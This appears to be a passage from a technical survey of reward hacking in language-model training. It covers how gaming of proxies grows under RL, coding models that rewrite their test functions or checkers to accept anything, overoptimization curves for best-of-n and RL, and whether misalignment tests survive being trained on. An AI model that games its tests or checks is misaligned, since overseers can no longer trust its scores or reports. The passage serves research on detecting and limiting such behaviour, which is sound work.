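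It also depends on whether training can make one part of an exploit common before the full exploit appears. Suppose the model must write its own test function, which it does once in 1,000 answers, and then make that function accept anything, which it does in 1 in 1,000 of those answers. The base policy combines the two moves once in a million answers. But if training makes the first move routine for a reason unrelated to the exploit, the full exploit appears about once every four steps, and RL can start to reinforce it. Best-of-n doesn't have this effect, because choosing an answer with the first move doesn't make the second more likely next time.

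### Why the factor isn't fixed

The fixed factor would be exact if every update multiplied each answer's probability by e^(0.1 × its reward) and then rescaled the total to 1. But a real update is based on sampled answers, which seldom include a rare behavior. In the simplest case, where only gaming answers earn reward, Rad and colleagues' equations imply that the log-odds rise at a speed proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of gaming. They rise 500 times more slowly when p is one in a million than when it is 50%. A behavior that starts 100 times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to become common, instead of taking 46 more steps as it would with a fixed factor.

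*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports an experiment that can test both versions. The company asked a small language model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, with a separate run for each word. In the table, each prediction has one adjustable constant, set to the median of the values that the five words imply.

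| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50%, observed | Fixed factor | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 19 | 10 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 32 | 24 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 50 | 76 |

The square-root rule does better, but its prediction for the rarest word is still too optimistic. The evidence is weak because each word had only one run and the starting rates are rough. The three lowest rates correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 answers.

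Prime Intellect's data are too limited to support its conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. At a rate of one in 640, the word appears in a batch of 128 answers about once every five steps, so the model had plenty of chances to find it. A one-in-a-million word would appear about once every 7,800 steps.

The growth factor can also depend on how common gaming already is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of those that are gamed. They show that the log-odds of gamed against correct answers change at the rate

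a × (1 − a) × (L + q × D)

D measures the difference between the weight changes that favor gaming and those that favor correct answers, and is never negative. L is positive if learning to be correct also pushes the model toward gaming, and negative if it pushes the model away. If L is negative, gaming has a tipping point. For example, with L = −0.2 and D = 1, gaming dies out if it makes up less than 20% of accepted answers and spreads if it makes up more. L and D change during training, so the tipping point moves too. Because of the factor a × (1 − a), all change slows as the checker comes to accept nearly everything, which can leave a model with a stable mixture of honest and gamed answers.

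In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report the largest test of whether anyone can predict when gaming begins. They recorded 325 GRPO runs in which two small models learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could pass by writing its own version. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers game the tests.

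Onset varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random seed. Predicting the median onset of five runs from five others with the same training recipe gave an average error of 24%. A model that gamed more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner. Sampling more answers per problem could bring onset forward, as expected if discovery is partly luck. Onset also depended heavily on the order of the problems. It came 97% later on average with four orderings chosen with the help of a simulator than with four ordinary ones.

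That simulator is a more flexible version of the odds model. It tracks the log-odds of gaming on each problem, but the size of each step depends on which answers the model samples, and gaming on one problem can raise the odds of gaming on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one with an average error of 11%. One recipe lowers both this average and the one for the five real runs. It used less than half the normal learning rate and has an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset, in which case the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator is still much more accurate, with an average error of 13% compared with 27% for the five real runs.

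### When gaming takes off, and when it doesn't

Anthropic's November 2025 study of RL in its production coding environments found that models that learned to game their tests also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Anthropic had described the exploits to the models, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents it first trained them on. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated both versions of the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

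When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings of the KL penalty. When the knowledge came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to use the exploits and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Even the Olmo models learned only after the researchers encouraged exploration by sampling larger groups of answers and loosening the cap on how much one update can raise an unlikely answer's probability. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to use the exploits. The models therefore had to try an exploit during training as well as know about it.

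Without such help, models often don't start gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce gaming with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Deng and colleagues saw models from the same family learn to game readily, but their main environment had one exploit that worked on every problem. With 26 exploits, a model gets less practice at each, and EleutherAI suspects that these models don't readily generalize gaming from one problem to another.

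*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) shows that a small share of gamed solutions in the fine-tuning data can be enough to start gaming in later RL. The models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but could also edit the file that stated the puzzle or the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to game through RL alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They kept every solution that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of those had passed by gaming. In the next round of RL, most of the larger models began gaming within 100 steps, and two reached peak gaming rates of 80–90%, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

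A follow-up experiment fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of gaming examples between 5%, 10% and 20%. The curve rose earlier when the share was larger. For one Llama model, all three curves leveled off at about 80%, as the odds model predicts if the examples only change the starting point. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% curve leveled off at about 19%, while the other two reached roughly half. Starting odds explain the delay in both models, but not where Qwen2.5-3B's curves leveled off.

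The starting point can also determine which exploit a model learns. A model that learned to game through RL alone changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could do, while one that had seen examples of gaming nearly always rewrote the checker to accept anything.

Training on a flawed proxy does not always increase the share of outputs it wrongly rewards. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming tasks with about three tests each, and others on the same tasks with about 100 different tests each. The short test suites often accepted wrong programs, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first step and did not grow over 400 steps, or in a follow-up twice as long. It stayed flat in two model families and declined in a third. On new problems, the models trained with the short suites did only 0.2 percentage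 points worse than the others.

About half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment were genuinely wrong, so the tests were flawed. But the programs looked like ordinary failed attempts, and all 55 in the largest category were different. There was no common trick that a model could learn on one task and use on the next, so gaming had little chance to compound. Zhang interprets this as RL selecting errors that the base policy already made. RL on a flawed proxy doesn't guarantee that gaming will rise with training.

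### Jumps and the choice of axis

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published the best-known early evidence that adaptation can fail suddenly. They trained RL agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood glucose management and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

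In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, and the true measure was their average commuting time. Small models merged, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. Stopping raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time, because the car on the ramp never completed its trip.

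A drop between a small model and a large one doesn't show that anything sudden happened during training. With the same one-in-a-million behavior and every run stopped at step 150, the final gaming rate is 14% if the log-odds rise by 0.08 a step, 77% at 0.10, and 98% at 0.12. If larger models learn somewhat faster, a plot of final results against model size will show a sharp change, even though every run followed a smooth curve of the same shape.

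In Rad and colleagues' model, too, accuracy changes gradually during each run, and the sharp transition comes from varying the checker. They compare the share of correct answers that a checker accepts with the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, their model predicts that training eventually removes the wrong answers. If the figures are reversed, wrong answers take over. Eventual accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% as the difference passes zero, but training approaches that limit more slowly the closer the difference is to zero. In their experiments with randomly corrupted test results, the direction of training reversed at the predicted point. The rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. A checker that catches 99% of wrong answers but always accepts one exploit would score very well on this measure and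 still fully reward that exploit.

The rise can be steep within a single run. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the rewarded word went from almost never appearing to appearing in half of all answers in roughly 20 steps. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with three exploits available. The true score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy score rose to 0.86. They define sustained gaming as a gaming rate of at least 25% in two evaluations in a row. It began around step 164, and the rate later approached 65%.

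This looks abrupt on a plot of the gaming rate, but the model had shown related abilities earlier. When Beigi and colleagues questioned saved copies of the model about a fixed set of programs, signs that it could judge correctness appeared around step 27. Signs that it could predict what the tests would accept followed around step 47, and reasoning about exploits around step 103. The gaming rate then rose from 25% near step 164 to 40% near step 180, which only doubled the odds of gaming. At that pace, climbing from 0.1% to 25% would take about 134 steps, so the visible takeoff could be the end of a steady rise that began near the start of the run. These two points are compatible with a steady rise but can't establish it.

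The definition of gaming also made the damage look later and more sudden than it was. Beigi and colleagues count a program as gaming only if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the full ones. Before such programs became more common, there was a rise in programs that passed the flawed tests but solved only part of the problem. This helps explain why the true score peaked about 60 steps before sustained gaming began. Deng and colleagues' measure instead overstates the damage, because it also counts correct programs that come with an overly lenient test function. A gaming rate of 50% in their experiments therefore doesn't mean that half of the programs are wrong.

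Plotting choices can hide a jump as well as create one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its models every 25 iterations, so a 20-step ramp could begin and end between two evaluations. Khalifa and colleagues smooth their curves with a rolling average, which makes any jump look more gradual. Averaging over several runs has the same effect if the jump happens at a different time in each run.

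When a model can game a proxy gradually, the true score may decline slowly whatever it is plotted against. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the facts that decided it. One flawed proxy checked that the cited facts were enough to justify the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Over 150 steps, the model padded its explanations, in one late example citing eight facts when only three were decisive. The proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871, so most of the final gap between the two runs was missed improvement rather than decline. Training on another flawed proxy, which couldn't distinguish certain related facts, did little or no harm.

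A real jump is easier to identify by plotting the log-odds of gaming against training steps than by plotting the rate. Steady compounding gives a straight line, however sudden the rise looks in percentages. The square-root rule gives a line that steepens until gaming reaches 50%. A sharp bend would suggest that something changed. Perhaps the model sampled an exploit for the first time or passed a tipping point of the kind that Moya and colleagues' equation allows. To see the early part of the line, a developer needs tens of thousands of answers from each saved copy of the model to estimate a rate of one in 10,000 even roughly.

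## Comparing the two curves on the same proxy

Separate studies of best-of-n and RL use different proxies, models and tasks, so we can learn little about selection and adaptation by comparing their gaming curves. In 2022, Gao and colleagues applied both methods to the same starting model and the same reward models. Their measurements are still the standard reference on how the two curves differ.

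### One gold model and many proxies

Measuring a gaming curve takes a great many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the target. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model from the GPT-3 family, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
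2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, marked the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these labels.
4. Best-of-n and RL each optimized the starting model against a proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

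The RL runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version. The main runs had no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the base policy's average was 0, and rescaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1.

Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but only on average over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", while best-of-100 returned a muddled description of a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado answer higher (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored the sponge answer higher (0.48 against −0.34).

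Two formulas fit the averages well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b differ between the methods and can vary with the proxy. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out candidates, without deriving them from a theory.

The best-of-n formula has been tested more strictly than the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results of new runs up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For RL, they fitted the formula to the early part of the curves and checked it against the rest, but this wasn't a true advance prediction.

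### Where each curve peaks

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b)

and the gold reward there is a²/(4b). The caption to one of the paper's charts gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.

For RL, the slope of ad − bd × ln d is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward there is b times this distance.

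The gain over the base policy falls to zero when the expression in brackets does. This happens at d = a/b for best-of-n, which is twice the peak distance, and at d = exp(a/b) for RL, which is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. Since KL is the square of d, best-of-n loses its entire gain at 4 times the KL of its peak, and RL at about 7.4 times.

The constants drop out if we let x be d divided by its value at the curve's peak, and measure gold reward as a share of its peak value. Every best-of-n curve then becomes x(2 − x), and every RL curve becomes x(1 − ln x).

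| Distance d, as a multiple of the peak distance | Gold reward under best-of-n | Gold reward under RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% of peak | 85% of peak |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.522 and b = 0.2 for RL. These constants are made up so that both curves peak at a gold reward of 1. Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples, and its gain falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. RL peaks at d = 5, or 25 nats, and its gain falls back to zero at d = 13.6, or about 185 nats.

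For best-of-n, the return to zero is mostly extrapolation. The experiment stopped at 10 nats, so it could reach zero again only on curves that peaked by 2.5 nats, or about n = 32.

The RL formula also fails near zero. Its slope grows without limit as d shrinks, which would imply an infinite rate of improvement from the first tiny change to the model. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried alternatives. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope but extrapolates much worse. A power law needs an extra constant, and its best fits were close to the logarithmic formula anyway.

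The flaw matters little in practice. If gold reward is normally distributed under the base policy with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at distance d can gain more than about 1.41 × d. In the numerical case, the RL formula exceeds this limit only when d is below about 0.01.

In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, whereas in the RL formula it is the gold reward at d = 1, because ln 1 is zero. Gao and colleagues found that RL's a was nearly the same for proxies of every size. According to the fit, then, all the proxies gave about the same gold reward at a distance of 1 nat, and a larger proxy helped by lowering b, which delays and raises the peak.

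The predicted RL peak is also very sensitive to b. In the numerical case, lowering b by a quarter moves the best-of-n peak from 4 nats to about 7, and the RL peak from 25 to about 142. A small error in fitting an RL curve can therefore cause a large error in predicting where the decline starts.

### How much of the difference comes from the axis

In the fits, RL needs more KL both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, although the same result could be read as a sign that RL is the gentler method.

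In the RL runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This means d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so an RL curve plotted against d looks much like one plotted against training time. For best-of-n, d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. In the numerical case, losing the whole gain takes 2.72 times as many steps as reaching the peak in RL, but about 164,000 times as many samples in best-of-n. A developer could easily go that far past the peak by accident in RL, but hardly in best-of-n.

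*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains where the square comes from. The earlier model gives a long answer half the time. Raising that share to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 70% gives 0.082. Doubling the change therefore about quadruples the KL and doubles d. It also doubles the average reward from a preference for long answers, so for small changes reward rises linearly with d.

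Bai and colleagues saw roughly this straight line through much of their RL training. They suggested that RL in this range may act much like choosing the best samples from the initial model, and that a bend in the line might mark the point where training starts to teach new behavior. But a straight line is weak evidence that RL is only doing something like selection rather than real adaptation, because almost any small change in a policy that hasn't yet been optimized for the reward produces one.

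RL also increases KL divergence through changes that have nothing to do with reward. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token (a word or part of a word). If training shifts the model's phrasing by 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats, the same as with best-of-60,000, even if neither the proxy nor the gold reward changes. But a very small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior a great deal, as Gao and colleagues point out.

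Waste could explain the different formulas, though, only if the wasted share of RL's KL grew as optimization continued. If the share were constant, the RL curve would be a stretched version of the best-of-n curve, with the same formula and different constants. In the numerical case, the useful share would have to be 24% halfway to the RL peak, 16% at the peak, and 9% when the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues didn't measure this share.

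One of their results counts against waste as the full explanation. When they added a penalty for moving away from the base policy, RL reached a higher proxy score at the same KL, so it was using KL more efficiently. If waste were the only difference between RL and best-of-n, the gold reward at a given KL should have improved too, but it didn't measurably do so. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

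Stretching and squeezing the horizontal axis can turn one curve that rises and falls into almost any other with the same peak height, so the different formulas are not, on their own, evidence that selection and adaptation game a proxy differently. But changing the axis cannot alter the height of a peak or the gold reward that accompanies a given proxy score.

Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted gold reward against proxy score, which both methods directly increase. The curves look much more alike on this plot, but two differences remain. In this experiment, RL started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed a larger increase in proxy score to match the early gains of best-of-n. It later peaked at a higher gold reward, so an RL run stopped at the right moment gave better answers than best-of-n.

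The paper doesn't explain either difference. The peak may be higher because best-of-n benefits from chance errors on individual answers, while RL has to find features that score well across many prompts. But this doesn't explain why RL's gap was larger at the start, since it should have made that gap smaller.

Using the proxy score as the axis also has limits, because RL can reach scores for which there is no best-of-n result to compare it with. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-60,000 reaches about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, and reaching 5.3 takes about 8 million samples.

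There may also be no single RL curve. Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings and say that other settings might show other trends. Problem order affected Deng and colleagues' coding runs, which makes this a serious concern.

KL remains useful for comparing runs of a single method. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the KL at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both. The larger model gave better answers throughout but gained less from optimization.

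### The policy that both methods approximate

Theory gives another reason to doubt that the two formulas reveal a deep difference. Suppose a developer allows a policy to move at most K nats from the base policy. The policy with the highest average proxy score within that limit has a simple form:

new probability = base probability × exp(t × proxy score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

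The constant t is as large as the limit allows. This operation is called exponential tilting, and RL with a KL penalty would reach the same policy if training fully succeeded, with t equal to 1 divided by the penalty weight. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that tilting only reweights answers the base policy could already give. Selection could therefore reach the same policy as an ideal RL run, given enough samples.

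*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proved that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Real language models choose each token based on the text before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the result to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, though the score must still be a sum over parts of the answer.

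Both proofs require n to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer requires about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token answer requires about 5 × 10²¹. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove only that the difference *per token* shrinks to zero, so the difference between whole answers could still be substantial.

When are the two policies exactly the same? Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n × u^(n−1), and tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(t × score). These agree for every answer only if

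score = top score + ((n − 1)/t) × ln u

The proxy must therefore have a maximum score, and the amounts by which answers fall short of it must follow an exponential distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that when scores never tie, exact equality holds only in this case.

Normally distributed scores have no ceiling, so the policies differ. Best-of-100 raises the average proxy score by 2.51 standard deviations. Tilting at the same KL of 3.6 nats raises it by 2.69, only 7% more. The two methods would look almost identical on a plot of average proxy score against KL.

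Tilting makes extreme answers far more likely than best-of-100 does. An answer six standard deviations above the average becomes about 270,000 times as likely under tilting, but at most 100 times as likely under best-of-100. Answers that score at least this high make up about one in 2,000 of the tilted policy's answers and one in 10 million of best-of-100's. If the extreme scores come from exploits, a developer who looked only at the average proxy score would miss most of the difference in gaming.

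Yang and colleagues also show that if a policy has the same KL as the tilted policy, its divergence from the tilted policy is t times its shortfall in average score. Here that divergence is 0.49 nats, more than the 0.37 nats needed to move a model from a 50–50 choice between two answers to 90–10.

When there are few possible answers, even the average scores can differ widely. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, give an example with three answers, with base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays well short of the best achievable trade-off between score and KL until n reaches about 50. They also show that softer selection, the method from the robot tests, can get arbitrarily close to the tilted policy. For a fixed t, the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

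Beirami and colleagues found in worked examples that best-of-n is very close to optimal when success means beating the base policy's answer, the measure that Sriraman and Block also use. But Aminian and colleagues point out that much of the theory assumes selection uses the true reward. Two nearly identical policies will do nearly equally well on a target with a fixed scale, however bad the proxy is, but two policies that only earn similar proxy scores may not.

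The ideal policy is the same for selection and adaptation, so any difference must come from how real methods depart from it. Best-of-n departs from it by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. Gao and colleagues' main RL runs had no KL penalty, so their objective didn't favor the ideal policy over others with the same proxy score.

### Later curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested the RL formula on a different kind of adaptation, direct preference training. This method adjusts a model's weights using pairs of answers that people have already compared, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training.

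"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three training methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. The target was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. As the allowed KL increased, this win rate generally rose and then fell. With looser KL limits, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Under one of the three methods, the largest model's win rate declined little or not at all.

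The RL formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But Rafailov and colleagues also report that a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about equally well. This isn't surprising, since the two formulas are hard to tell apart near the peak, especially with noisy win rates. The data show that direct preference training can go too far, but not that adaptation has a characteristic shape.

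The decline may also have a different cause. Suppose the data contain one comparison in which answer A is preferred to answer B and another in which B is preferred to A. Rafailov and colleagues show that a model can satisfy the training objective equally well by splitting its probability between A and B or by moving it to a third answer that appears in no comparison. A bad answer can therefore become common in direct preference training without ever being scored, whereas in RL the proxy has to give it a high score before training reinforces it. A good fit to the same formula therefore doesn't identify the mechanism.

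Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the amount of preference data affects the gain. Gao and colleagues had varied this too, but found no clean formula. The new law is that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget.

The theory assumes that each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. A policy that moves K nats of KL divergence from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. Even with exact knowledge of those answers' rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best one, which is at most about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above average.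 The smaller limit applies, so a KL budget much larger than log M brings no further benefit and risks gaming.

The data limit rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n they tried. For the smallest proxy size, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

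This is strong evidence that the benefit of extra comparisons diminishes quickly, though for the smallest proxies it hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The evidence also concerns the height of the peak. The law gives an upper bound on the gain but has no term for the decline beyond the peak, so it doesn't replace Gao and colleagues' formulas.

Aouad and colleagues report that the law holds for policy tilting as well as best-of-n, with almost the same fit (99.1% for the smallest proxies). They describe tilting as an idealized form of RL, but their procedure trains no policy. It takes the same 8,192 answers, gives each a weight of exp(t × proxy score), and computes the weighted average of their gold rewards. The weighting can't add new answers or make any answer more than 8,192 times as likely as it was in the pool. This is selection by the practical test, since the candidates would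 have been the same without the proxy. The close agreement therefore shows that the law holds for two ways of choosing from one pool, but it is no evidence about adaptation. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

### What the 2022 experiment left out

The gold model is itself only a reward model. On the question about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". Gaming that also raises the gold score therefore counts as improvement. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that the proxy and gold models may make related mistakes. If human raters replaced the gold model, the decline could begin earlier or go further.

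They also excluded models that actively manipulate the proxy, which is the adversarial effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. They judged their models too weak to do this, but warned that more capable models might, and that the formulas could then break down, possibly abruptly.

Models can now tamper with their own scoring, as Deng and colleagues' models did with their test function. The smaller of these models had 0.6 billion parameters, half as many as the language model in most of Gao and colleagues' runs, so greater capability explains only part of the change. Access also matters, because a coding model may be able to edit its own tests, while a model that sends text to a separate reward model has nothing to overwrite.

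This limits how far anyone can extrapolate an RL curve. A formula fitted to the early part of a run describes exploits the model has already tried. If the model discovers halfway through training that it can rewrite its tests, the earlier points don't reflect that exploit. Extrapolating a best-of-n curve is less risky, because going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 can make an exploit at most 60 times as likely.

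## Screening once, screening repeatedly and training on the test

Developers can apply selection and adaptation to whole models as well as to single answers. They can use a test for misalignment to choose which finished models to keep, or they can make it part of the score that a model trains on. In 2025 MacDermott analyzed how each use affects the test.

### Discarding failures or training them away

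Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models and 90 produce misaligned ones, and nine of each pass. If the developer discards every failure and starts again from a new idea, the first model to pass has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of being aligned. Finding a model that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

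Suppose the developer instead penalizes the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes, so training can make it pass without changing its goals. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10% of them are aligned, the same as with no test. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott admits that the 10% is a judgment, because nobody can be sure what path training will take.

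Screening achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, then passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. MacDermott notes that several decent tests can together be as good as one very good one. With these numbers, if the tests' errors were independent, a model would have to pass seven of them for the probability to exceed 50%.

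The ideas may not be independent either. One reader objected that alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. After one failure and then a pass, the probability falls back to 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that no idea works. A developer who keeps retraining until something passes gets an aligned model 10% of the time, so screening hasn't helped. MacDermott agreed that the method only helps if some ideas work and others don't.

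A published reply argues that training signals and tests differ only in degree, since ordinary training already rewards many things that go along with alignment. It says a developer should weigh the odds that training produces an aligned model against how much likelier aligned models are than misaligned ones to pass the test. Training on the test usually makes it worse at telling the two apart but may raise the odds of alignment. In MacDermott's main case, if training on the test makes every model pass, it beats screening only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to over 50%. In the weak case, going from 1% to just over 2% is enough. A developer therefore gives up less by training on a weak test than on a strong one. The reply has no data on how much training on a test would raise the share of aligned models, and a long discussion between the two sides ended without agreement.

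### When earlier scores guide the next attempt

The 50% figure also depends on the developer starting over after each failure. Most developers would look at what went wrong and adjust the model. Suppose the developer patches each failed model once, and some patches make the model pass without affecting whether it is aligned.

| Share of failed models that pass after a patch | Share of passing models that are aligned |
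|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% |

This developer never includes the test in the training score, but the candidates would have been different without the test, so the process is partly adaptation. It removes most of the test's value once half the patches work.

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they reuse a test set. If they score k models on the same m test items, each score differs from the model's true accuracy by chance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains how large this error can get. It grows as √(ln k / m) if the researchers choose all k models in advance, but can grow as √(k/m) if they can use earlier scores to choose later models. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, these rates give 0.026 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors.

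*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how a single adaptive step is enough to produce the faster rate. The task has two possible labels, and k models guess at random. A researcher keeps the models that scored above 50% and combines them into a final model by majority vote. Each model kept was slightly lucky on this test set, and the vote adds up their luck. The table gives expected scores on 10,000 items. On new items, every model, including the final one, is right half the time.

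| Random models tried | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 96.3% |

The researcher needs only the scores for this, and never sees a correct label.

The textbook also proves that no adaptive strategy can do much better. A score on m items can take only m + 1 values, so a researcher who reacts to scores in a fixed way has at most m + 1 possible next models after each one. Over k rounds, these possibilities form a tree of roughly (m + 1)^k models. The researcher's strategy determines the whole tree before the first score arrives, so the formula for models chosen in advance applies to it. The logarithm of the tree's size is about k × ln(m + 1), which gives an error of √(k × ln(m + 1) / m), or √(k/m) times a factor that grows very slowly. Adaptation can therefore do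 as much damage as selection from a pool of roughly (m + 1)^k models, though the researcher only has to build k of them.

### Real benchmarks are far from the worst case

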